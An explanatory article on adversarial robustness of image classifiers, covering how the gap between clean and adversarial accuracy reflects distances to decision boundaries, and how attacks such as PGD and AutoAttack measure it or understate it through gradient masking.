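# The gap between clean and adversarial accuracy, and what it shows about the decision boundaries of image classifiers

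## What clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and the gap measure

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" and "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples, and the best of them label nearly every picture correctly on some standard test sets. The same networks go wrong on pictures that someone has deliberately altered, even when the change is too slight for a person to see. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, intended to make the model give the wrong output. Researchers therefore report both a classifier's clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, and its adversarial accuracy,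 measured on images altered in the worst way that a set limit allows. The gap is the difference between these two accuracies.

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with 10,000 of the images reserved for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a point x in a space of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, with every coordinate scaled between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function f that maps x to one score for each class. Its prediction, c(x), is the class with the highest score.

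The decision boundary is the set of points at which a classifier's prediction changes. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes i and j as the points where their scores tie, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). A tie changes the prediction only where no third class scores higher. They add that a classifier can be described entirely by its boundaries. In these terms, an adversarial example is a point very near a real image but on the wrong side of a boundary.

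### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that small perturbations can make neural networks misclassify images, and named the perturbed images adversarial examples. This is surprising in a network that does well on new photographs, because a small perturbation cannot change what a photograph shows. They took an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest perturbation r that made the network assign that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact search is too hard, so they used an approximate optimiser, which found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

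Their comparison with random noise used two small networks that misclassified only about 1.6% of the test digits in MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten numerals. After the optimiser altered the images by roughly 0.06 per pixel, the networks classified none of them correctly. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 was some sixteen times larger and made the digits hardly readable, yet the networks still classified about half of them correctly, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

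A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker does not even need a search. Their fast gradient sign method works out, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss L (the measure of error that training tries to make small), and then moves every value by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

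x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The same type of network misclassified only about 1% of the unaltered images. Logistic regression, which is not a deep network, had the same weakness. Its error in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

### Norms and budgets

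Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation differently from Goodfellow and colleagues, and both measures are still in use. For a perturbation δ with coordinates δ₁, …, δ_d:

- ℓ2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- ℓ∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, the biggest change to any single value.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm an attacker's perturbation may have. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker choose any point in a ball around the image, and an ℓ∞ budget any point in a cube. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, adopted the settings that have become usual. For CIFAR-10, these are an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the setting is an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

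Budgets such as 8/255 are written as fractions because computers usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image rise or fall by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can instead move a single value by half the range, or move every value by a little over 2 steps. Moving every value by 8 steps gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over that budget. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, and an accuracy measured under one budget can't be converted into an accuracy under the other.

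Croce and colleagues use thresholds at which no permitted change should alter the true label. Some limit is clearly necessary, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*). It is less certain that 8/255 is low enough. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images attacked at this budget and estimated from a small sample that the original label no longer fit about a tenth of them. If that is right, a classifier that always agreed with people would still have a gap, because the test would mark it wrong on those images.

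*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises another objection, that 8/255 is unrealistic as a model of real attacks because simple detection algorithms catch nearly all the images altered at that setting. This is a serious objection for security, but it matters less for the study of decision boundaries, where ε is only the radius within which researchers look for a boundary.

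### The two accuracies and the gap

Take n test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then:

clean accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[c(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

adversarial accuracy at ε = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[c(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

gap at ε = clean accuracy − adversarial accuracy at ε

The minimum in the middle line makes adversarial accuracy a worst-case quantity, so one successful perturbation is enough to count an image as a failure. Since δ = 0 is always permitted, adversarial accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. An image that the model misclassifies without any perturbation lowers both accuracies equally, so it does not affect the gap. The gap is therefore the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*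 (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) calls this share the boundary error. The gap is zero at ε = 0 and cannot shrink as ε grows, so a reported gap means little without its norm and budget.

Researchers cannot try every δ, so they run attacks such as AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. These may miss a perturbation that exists, which would make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

The gap is informative only alongside the clean accuracy, because a poor classifier can have a small gap. A classifier that labels every image "ship" scores 10% on the CIFAR-10 test set, where 1,000 of the 10,000 images are ships, and it also scores 10% under any attack, so its gap is zero. When Mądry and colleagues used a strong attack to train networks that were too small, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class.

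### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ until the average loss on the training images is low. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, asks for a low loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller gradient-sign steps and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. On CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of 2/255 with a total budget of 8/255. The outer minimisation then updates θ on the altered images. Each update changes which perturbations raise the loss most, so the attack must be rerun each time. A network trained this way is a robust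 model, and one trained only on unaltered images is a standard model.

### Two differences under one name

Adversarial training usually narrows the gap, but it usually also lowers clean accuracy. The clean-accuracy drop is the clean accuracy of a comparable standard model minus that of the robust model, and it is a separate quantity from the gap.

| | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Gap |
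|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (standard) | 96% | 1% | 95 points |
| Model B (robust) | 88% | 52% | 36 points |

The gap is the difference between one model's accuracy on the clean test images and on adversarial versions of them. The drop in clean accuracy is the difference between two models on the same unaltered images, here 96 − 88 = 8 points. The gap and the drop can move in opposite directions. Suppose a better training method raises model B's clean accuracy to 92% and leaves its adversarial accuracy at 52%. The drop halves to 4 points, while the gap widens from 36 to 40 points even though neither of model B's accuracies has fallen.

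The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the most effective attack they ran. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points, and the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy in the resulting network was 41.5 points. Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST, it cut the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

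Much of the literature uses the term "trade-off" without specifying which quantity it refers to. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use it when they ask why clean accuracy falls under robust training. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, likewise use it to mean a gain in adversarial accuracy accompanied by a loss of clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) scores the trade-off by the mean of a single model's clean and adversarial accuracy, which measures neither the gap between them nor the clean accuracy lost through robust training. In its comparison of training methods on CIFAR-10, AWP has 81.11% clean and 50.09% adversarial accuracy, while SOVR has 81.90% and 49.40%. SOVR has a slightly higher mean but a wider gap, 32.5 points against 31.0. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*,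 uses "accuracy gap" for the clean accuracy lost through robust training, which he measures for 186 robust models.

It is also easy to add the gap within one model to the difference in clean accuracy between two models without noticing. Bartoldson and colleagues open by comparing the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 100%, with a best adversarial accuracy of little more than 70%, and call the difference a gap, but the two records belong to different models. Their model that ranks first on the RobustBench leaderboard has 93.68% clean and 73.71% adversarial accuracy at 8/255, a gap of 20.0 points. The best standard model that Bunzel lists has 99.5% clean accuracy, 5.8 points higher. The 25.8 points between the standard model's clean accuracy and the robust model's adversarial accuracy are the sum of these two differences.

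The 20-point gap raises two questions. One is what a gap of this size shows about the shape of the decision boundary, beyond the fact that the boundary passes close to many images. The researchers who discovered adversarial examples already disagreed about that shape. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare pockets that random sampling would hardly ever hit, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to networks behaving too much like linear functions.

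It is unclear whether better training can remove the gap. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues hoped that robust networks might be achievable. A year later Tsipras, Mądry and colleagues constructed a simple classification task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. They suggested that the conflict seen on real images may also be unavoidable.

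## The gap as the share of images close to the decision boundary

An image's margin is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. The gap at a budget ε is therefore the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a margin of at most ε. Gaps at several budgets show how margins are distributed among the correctly classified images.

### Splitting the adversarial error

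Zhang and colleagues work with errors instead of accuracies. The clean error is the share of unaltered images that a model gets wrong, and the adversarial error at ε is the share that it gets wrong under the worst change within the budget. They split the adversarial error into a sum:

adversarial error at ε = clean error + boundary error at ε

To see why this holds, take an image x with true label y. It counts towards the adversarial error if the model gives a label other than y to at least one point x′ no further than ε from x. If the model already mislabels x, then x itself is such a point, and the image belongs to the clean error. If the model labels x correctly, its prediction must change somewhere on the straight line from x to x′. The boundary then lies within ε of x, and the image belongs to the boundary error. No image can belong to both, so the shares add up. Since each accuracy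 is 1 minus the matching error,

gap at ε = (1 − clean error) − (1 − adversarial error at ε) = boundary error at ε

Zhang and colleagues state the result for two classes, where a single score is positive for one class and negative for the other. It carries over to any number of classes, because the argument only asks whether a label is y or not. The same reduction works for the scores, which researchers also call logits. The logit margin is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

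m(x) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x)

The model predicts y exactly when m(x) is positive, so the points where m(x) = 0 form the boundary of the region labelled y, as *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) observes. Suppose a photograph of a cat lies 0.3 from the region labelled "dog" and 0.5 from the region labelled "frog", with every other class further away. Its margin is 0.3, and it counts once towards the gap at any budget of 0.3 or more, whichever wrong label an attack produces.

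The gap leaves out images that the model already misclassifies, although these can also lie close to the boundary. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) distinguishes two curves. The robustness curve plots the adversarial error against ε, so it starts at the clean error. The margin curve plots the share of all images, right or wrong, that lie within ε of a boundary, so it starts at zero. The gap also starts at zero and never rises above the margin curve. The two are equal only when no misclassified image lies within ε of the boundary.

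### The margins of two CIFAR-10 models

Write r(x) for the margin of image x. The gap is then a product of two factors:

gap at ε = clean accuracy × (share of correctly classified images with r(x) ≤ ε)

As a function of ε, the factor in brackets is the cumulative distribution of margins among correctly classified images. It reaches one half when ε equals the median margin. Its increase between two values of ε is the share of these images whose margins fall between those values.

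Paiton and colleagues report accuracies that illustrate this in a study of boundary shape. They compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a standard model and a robust model adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The accuracies below are theirs, and the other columns are calculated from them by subtraction and division.

| ℓ2 budget | Standard: accuracy | Standard: gap | Standard: share within ε | Robust: accuracy | Robust: gap | Robust: share within ε |
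|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 0 | 0% | 90.83% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 43.82 | 46% | 86.29% | 4.54 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 93.34 | 98% | 79.93% | 10.90 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 95.25 | 100% | 65.4% | 25.43 | 28% |
| 1 | 0% | 95.25 | 100% | 36.33% | 54.50 | 60% |
| 2 | 0% | 95.25 | 100% | 2.72% | 88.11 | 97% |

At a budget of 0.1, the standard model's gap is 95.25 − 51.43 = 43.82 points, or 46% of its clean accuracy. Nearly half of the images it gets right therefore lie within 0.1 of the boundary, so its median margin is just above 0.1. Almost all lie within 0.25. Of the images the robust model gets right, 28% lie within 0.5 of the boundary and 60% within 1, so its median margin is between 0.5 and 1. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives medians of about 0.11 for the standard model and 0.84 for the robust one. A change of length 0.11 spread evenly over an image's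 3,072 values alters each value by about half a colour step, and a change of length 0.84 alters each by nearly four.

The shares are whole percentages because Paiton and colleagues measured margins on only 100 test images, ten from each class. Each accuracy in the table is the model's test accuracy multiplied by the share of those 100 images that it still classifies correctly (for example, 95.25% × 0.54 = 51.43%). With 100 images, a share near one half has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Both models label all 100 images correctly, so the sample may favour easy images with larger margins. The measured distances are also upper bounds, because the search may have missed a nearer point on the boundary.

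*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from a larger sample of 1,000 images. It tested a CIFAR-10 model from the same public library, also trained against ℓ2 perturbations. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5 was 70.3%, compared with 65.4% in the table, a difference that sampling alone could easily produce. Errors of this size are too small to explain the contrast between 46% and 5% of images within 0.1 of the boundary.

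Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measured margins on a much larger scale in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. For 19 robust models on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they searched for the boundary point nearest to each of the 10,000 test images. They then compared the share of images that each model classified correctly with a margin above 8/255 to the model's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. They would be equal if the searches were perfect, so the differences measure how far the searches fell short.

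### What a gap at one budget leaves out

The standard model's gap stops growing at 95.25 points because an attack can only turn correct answers into wrong ones, so the gap can't exceed clean accuracy. Two models in the comparison by Ngnawé and colleagues have the same network design and almost identical gaps, 31.8 and 31.5 points. The first is a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from their decomposition, and it has 84.92% clean and 53.08% adversarial accuracy. The second is a CIFAR-100 model with 60.38% and 28.86%. Despite the similar gaps, the boundary lies within 8/255 of 37% of the images that the first model classifies correctly, compared with 52% for the second. Dividing the gap by clean accuracy gives these percentages and removes the effect of the limit, so it is the better figure for comparing margins between models of unequal accuracy.

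Dividing does not help with a classifier that always gives the same answer, because it has no boundary and so no gap. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which such a classifier is more accurate under attack than one that is perfect on clean inputs. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between neighbouring stripes of width ε. The perfect classifier must change its answer wherever two stripes meet, so every input lies within ε of its boundary and an attack can always make it wrong. The constant classifier is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

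Even when two models are equally accurate, which one has the smaller gap may depend on the perturbation budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) draws two boundaries that both separate a set of points perfectly. A smooth boundary runs within ε of half the points and stays more than 2ε from the rest. Every point lies between ε and 2ε from a wavy boundary. At a budget of ε, the smooth boundary has a gap of 50 percentage points and the wavy one has none. At 2ε, the smooth boundary's gap is still 50 percentage points, while the wavy one's is 100.

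Such reversals can happen any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers for which one classifier has lower adversarial error than the other at every budget on the first list and higher adversarial error at every budget on the second. Neither classifier in their construction makes any clean errors, so the gap equals the adversarial error and the result holds for the gap too.

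They also found reversals among small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training gave an adversarial error of 38% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 68% at 4/255 and 92% at 8/255. A network trained with a method by Wong and Kolter, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, had errors of 43%, 57% and 73% at the same budgets. Of the four robust training methods compared, adversarial training was the best at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Each error includes the images misclassified without any perturbation, but subtracting the error at one budget from the error at another removes them. So the adversarially trained network had 54% of all test images at margins between 1/255 and 8/255, compared with 30% for the network trained on the provable bound.

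A robustness curve can also show when a model was trained too narrowly for one budget. Risse and colleagues found that on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the curve of one type of robust model changed slope at about the training budget. They suggest that training may have pushed the boundary only just past that distance. Such a model would look better if the gap were measured at the training budget than if it were measured slightly beyond it. Yet 12 of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness that they surveyed from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for only one budget.

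Rankings of newer models have the same problem. Scionis and colleagues evaluated 30 robust models at a range of budgets. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. For example, at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a model trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations had 70.3% adversarial accuracy and a model trained against three norms at once had 58.9%, but the second model did better at larger budgets. It also had a slightly larger area under the curve of adversarial accuracy against budget, which equals the average margin if misclassified images count as zero. Reversals beyond the usual budget were rarer under the ℓ∞ norm, where Scionis and colleagues found only one pair.

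The shape of the curve can also depend on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve along the ε axis. But when they place points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic boundary, the norm changes the curve's shape. The ℓ2 curve jumps from 0 to 100% at that distance, while the ℓ∞ curve climbs in steps because the same points lie at different ℓ∞ distances from the parabola.

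### Why a confident prediction can have a small margin

Finding the margin of an image takes a search, whereas a network computes its logit margin every time it classifies an image. It would be convenient if the logit margin could stand in for the distance to the boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes and a single score w·x + b, the two quantities are directly related. Risse and colleagues give the margin as

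r(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

where ‖w‖_q is the ordinary length of the weight vector w for ℓ2 margins and the sum of its absolute values for ℓ∞ margins. The score must be divided by the steepness of the classifier before it becomes a distance.

In a deep network the steepness varies from place to place, and a Lipschitz constant puts a ceiling on it. The number L is a Lipschitz constant of the network if its vector of scores never changes by more than L times the change in the image:

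‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

An attacker who adds δ can then move the scores by at most L‖δ‖₂. To change the prediction, the attacker has to close the logit margin m(x), and the most efficient way is to lower the correct score and raise a rival's by the same amount. A movement of length s in that direction closes a difference of √2 · s. The attack therefore fails unless √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂ is at least m(x), which means that

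r(x) ≥ m(x) / (√2 · L)

With a logit margin of 5 and L = 10, the boundary is at least 0.35 away. With L = 100, the same logit margin guarantees a distance of only 0.035. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) states the bound for other norms, where a different constant replaces √2. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also treats the general case. L only has to be valid in the ball that the bound covers, and this local Lipschitz constant may be much smaller than one valid for all images.

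The class with the second-highest score need not have the nearest decision boundary. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses a separate constant for each pair of classes and takes the smallest of the resulting distances. Suppose "dog" trails "cat" by 2 and the difference between their scores can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, while "frog" trails "cat" by 3 but that difference can change by up to 10. The guaranteed distance is 0.5 to "dog" but only 0.3 to "frog".

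If the logit margin is large and L is small, the inequality guarantees that the boundary is far away. The boundary can also be far away when the logit margin is small, because the scores may be almost flat around the image. Brau and colleagues describe an ideal two-class case in which the difference between the scores changes at a rate of exactly 1 near the boundary, so the logit margin there equals the distance to the boundary. Ordinary training does nothing to produce this property.

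A useful value of L is also hard to obtain. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid L, but Brau and colleagues note that the result is usually far too large, so the guaranteed distance is tiny. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such numerical bounds on standard pretrained networks vacuous. Some researchers instead build networks whose L is 1 by design. For these networks, the bound gives a certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed distance of at least ε. Certified accuracy can't exceed the true adversarial accuracy, so subtracting it from clean accuracy gives an upper limit on the gap.

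Confidence is also limited as a measure of distance because it depends on the scale of the network's scores. With two classes, the probability of the predicted class is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the logit margin, so a logit margin of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. Multiplying every score by ten raises the logit margin to 20 and the confidence above 99.9999%. The same class still has the highest score at every point, so the boundary and the margins don't change. L grows tenfold along with the logit margin, so the bound doesn't change either. Training that rewards large logit margins can therefore increase them without moving the boundary away from any image.

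A network can also be confident about an image close to the decision boundary, as adversarial examples show. Goodfellow and colleagues altered MNIST digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, and the network gave confident wrong answers. When the network had classified the original digit correctly, the boundary had to lie between the original and the altered digit, so the altered digit's margin was at most 0.25.

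In robust models, confidence is a better guide to margin than these arguments imply. Ngnawé and colleagues ranked test images by margin and by logit margin, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they agree on every pair of images and 0 if they agree on half. For 30 of their 32 models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. A τ of 0.75 means that the rankings agree on seven out of eight pairs. A Lipschitz constant alone would not produce this agreement, because it limits how large the logit margin can be at a given distance from the boundary, but an image nearer the boundary can still have the larger logit margin.

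For the two remaining models, τ was only 0.28 and 0.43. The model at 0.43 had 93.69% clean and 63.89% adversarial accuracy, among the best in the comparison, so high adversarial accuracy does not guarantee that confidence is a reliable measure of distance to the boundary. A threshold on its logit margin that caught 95% of the images within 8/255 of the boundary would also have flagged 83% of the images further away. Both models were trained with methods that directly enlarge the margin in input space, but it is unclear whether this caused the mismatch. Ngnawé and colleagues then used 5,000 images to train a small network to estimate margins from each model's internal features. Its estimates raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62, so the features contained information about distance to the boundary that was missing from the logit margin.

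## How attacks measure the gap, and when they understate it

Measuring the gap exactly would mean deciding, for every correctly classified test image, whether the network gives a different label to any point within ε of it. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Croce and colleagues point out that this is true even for networks with a single layer. Many networks are built from units that either pass on their input or output zero. If we know which units are on, the network is a linear function and the question is easy, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and an exact method may have to check many of them. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) ran a leading verification program on a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified none of the first ten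 images.

Researchers estimate adversarial accuracy by attacking the network. A successful attack finds a point within ε of the image that the network misclassifies, which proves that the boundary lies within ε of the image. A failed attack doesn't prove that the boundary is farther away, because a better search might have succeeded. If a model has 90% clean accuracy and classifies 60% of the images correctly under attack, its true adversarial accuracy is at most 60% and its gap is at least 30 points.

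### Projected gradient descent

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues also used inside adversarial training. With an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each value of the image x. The result is the starting point x⁽⁰⁾.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
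3. Move every value by a step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Return any value that is now more than ε from its original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection, P.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and check whether the label has changed.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

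Suppose a pixel's red value is 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the random start moves the value to 123 and the gradient is positive at every step, the value rises to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. With an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it exceeds that length.

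PGD can fail even when adversarial examples are plentiful. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that PGD's success depends heavily on the step size, which the user has to choose. It also found that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so using many steps does not make an attack strong.

The loss function can cause a worse failure. PGD normally maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss is

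∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓf_y + Σ over i ≠ y of p_i ∇ₓf_i

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to zero. The computer may then round the gradient to zero, and the attack stops changing the image. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant has this effect without moving the boundary. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model with very large scores and 81.30% clean accuracy. An attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy to 79.67%, a gap of less than 2 points. Other attacks reduced it to 40.22%, a gap of 41 points.

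### Attacks that estimate the margin

PGD tests whether it can change an image's label within a fixed perturbation budget. Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so they estimate the image's margin directly.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2016, treats the network as linear around the current point. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary with class j is then

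|f_y(x) − f_j(x)| / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖₂

DeepFool moves to the nearest of these approximate boundaries, recalculates, and stops when the label changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack of 2017 instead minimises a sum of two terms, which in its untargeted form is

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(f_y(x + δ) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x + δ), 0)

The squared length keeps the perturbation small, and the other term is positive until a wrong class scores as high as the correct one. The attack tries several values of c and keeps the shortest perturbation that works. Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) uses linear approximations as DeepFool does, but after crossing the boundary it moves back towards the original image and searches for a closer crossing.

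One run of such an attack gives a distance for every image, and so an estimate of the gap at every budget. Each distance is an upper bound on the margin, as were the distances that Paiton and colleagues measured. On a public copy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, FAB reduced accuracy to 44.75% at 8/255, and the best version of PGD reduced it to 44.28%. FAB found no adversarial examples for a 2020 model by Xiao and colleagues with 79.28% clean accuracy, although other attacks reduced that model's accuracy to below 20%.

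### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Since each attack fails on some models, Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack. It runs them in order, each on the images that have survived so far:

- **APGD on the cross-entropy loss.** APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point found.
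- **Targeted APGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR).** This attack aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.
- **Targeted FAB.** It looks for the nearest boundary with each of the same nine classes.
- **Square Attack.** It makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's scores and no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

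In its basic form, the DLR loss of a correctly classified image is minus the difference between the highest and second-highest scores, divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest. Scores of 10, 8 and 5 give a loss of −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying every score by a hundred doesn't change the loss, so large scores can no longer make the gradient vanish.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, using the same settings throughout. For all but one model, they measured lower adversarial accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

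RobustBench made AutoAttack the common test. Its maintainers run the attack themselves at fixed budgets, so the models' developers don't choose the settings. Croce and colleagues admit only models that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same answer each time for the same image, and don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Models that break these conditions often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard shows that result too. Bunzel notes that the leaderboard has no standard models for comparison, so it shows the gap within each robust model but not how much robust training reduced clean accuracy.

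### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack can succeed only if the gradients lead towards adversarial examples. Under gradient masking they don't, so the gap looks small even though the decision boundary is as close to the inputs as before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens. Gradients may be missing or wrong because an operation has no useful derivative, change randomly between runs, or vanish or explode. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year, seven relied on such effects. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

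The table compares adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after stronger attacks, at a budget of about 8/255. The gaps are calculated from the accuracies.

| Model | Clean | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | 40.1 | 43.1 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019) | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% | 25.9 | 65.9 |
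| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | 79.28% | 52.4% | 7.40% | 26.9 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble everything everywhere (2024) | 88.9% | 61.8% | 10.9% | 27.1 | 78.0 |

On the original figures, 28% of the images that Wang and Zhang's model classified correctly seemed to lie close enough to its decision boundary for a perturbation within the budget to cross it. The true share is at least 71%. Croce and Hein found that the model's accuracy under APGD was 69.62% with the cross-entropy loss, but only 29.73% with the DLR loss.

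The model in the last row passed AutoAttack itself. Ensemble everything everywhere makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and combines predictions from several layers of the network by an unusual ranking rule. Attacks on it also produced perturbations that looked like the target class, as they do on many robust models, which gave its developers more reason for confidence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) broke it using only known techniques. PGD with 500 steps reduced its accuracy from 61.8% to 54.0%. They then replaced the ranking rule with a plain average, attacked this easier model, and tried the resulting images on the real one, reducing its accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradients over many random runs reduced it to 27.5%, more steps and a different loss reduced it to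 11.3%, and combining this with a second attack reduced it to 10.9%. They used only 100 test images, but the drop of about 51 points is far larger than the sampling error.

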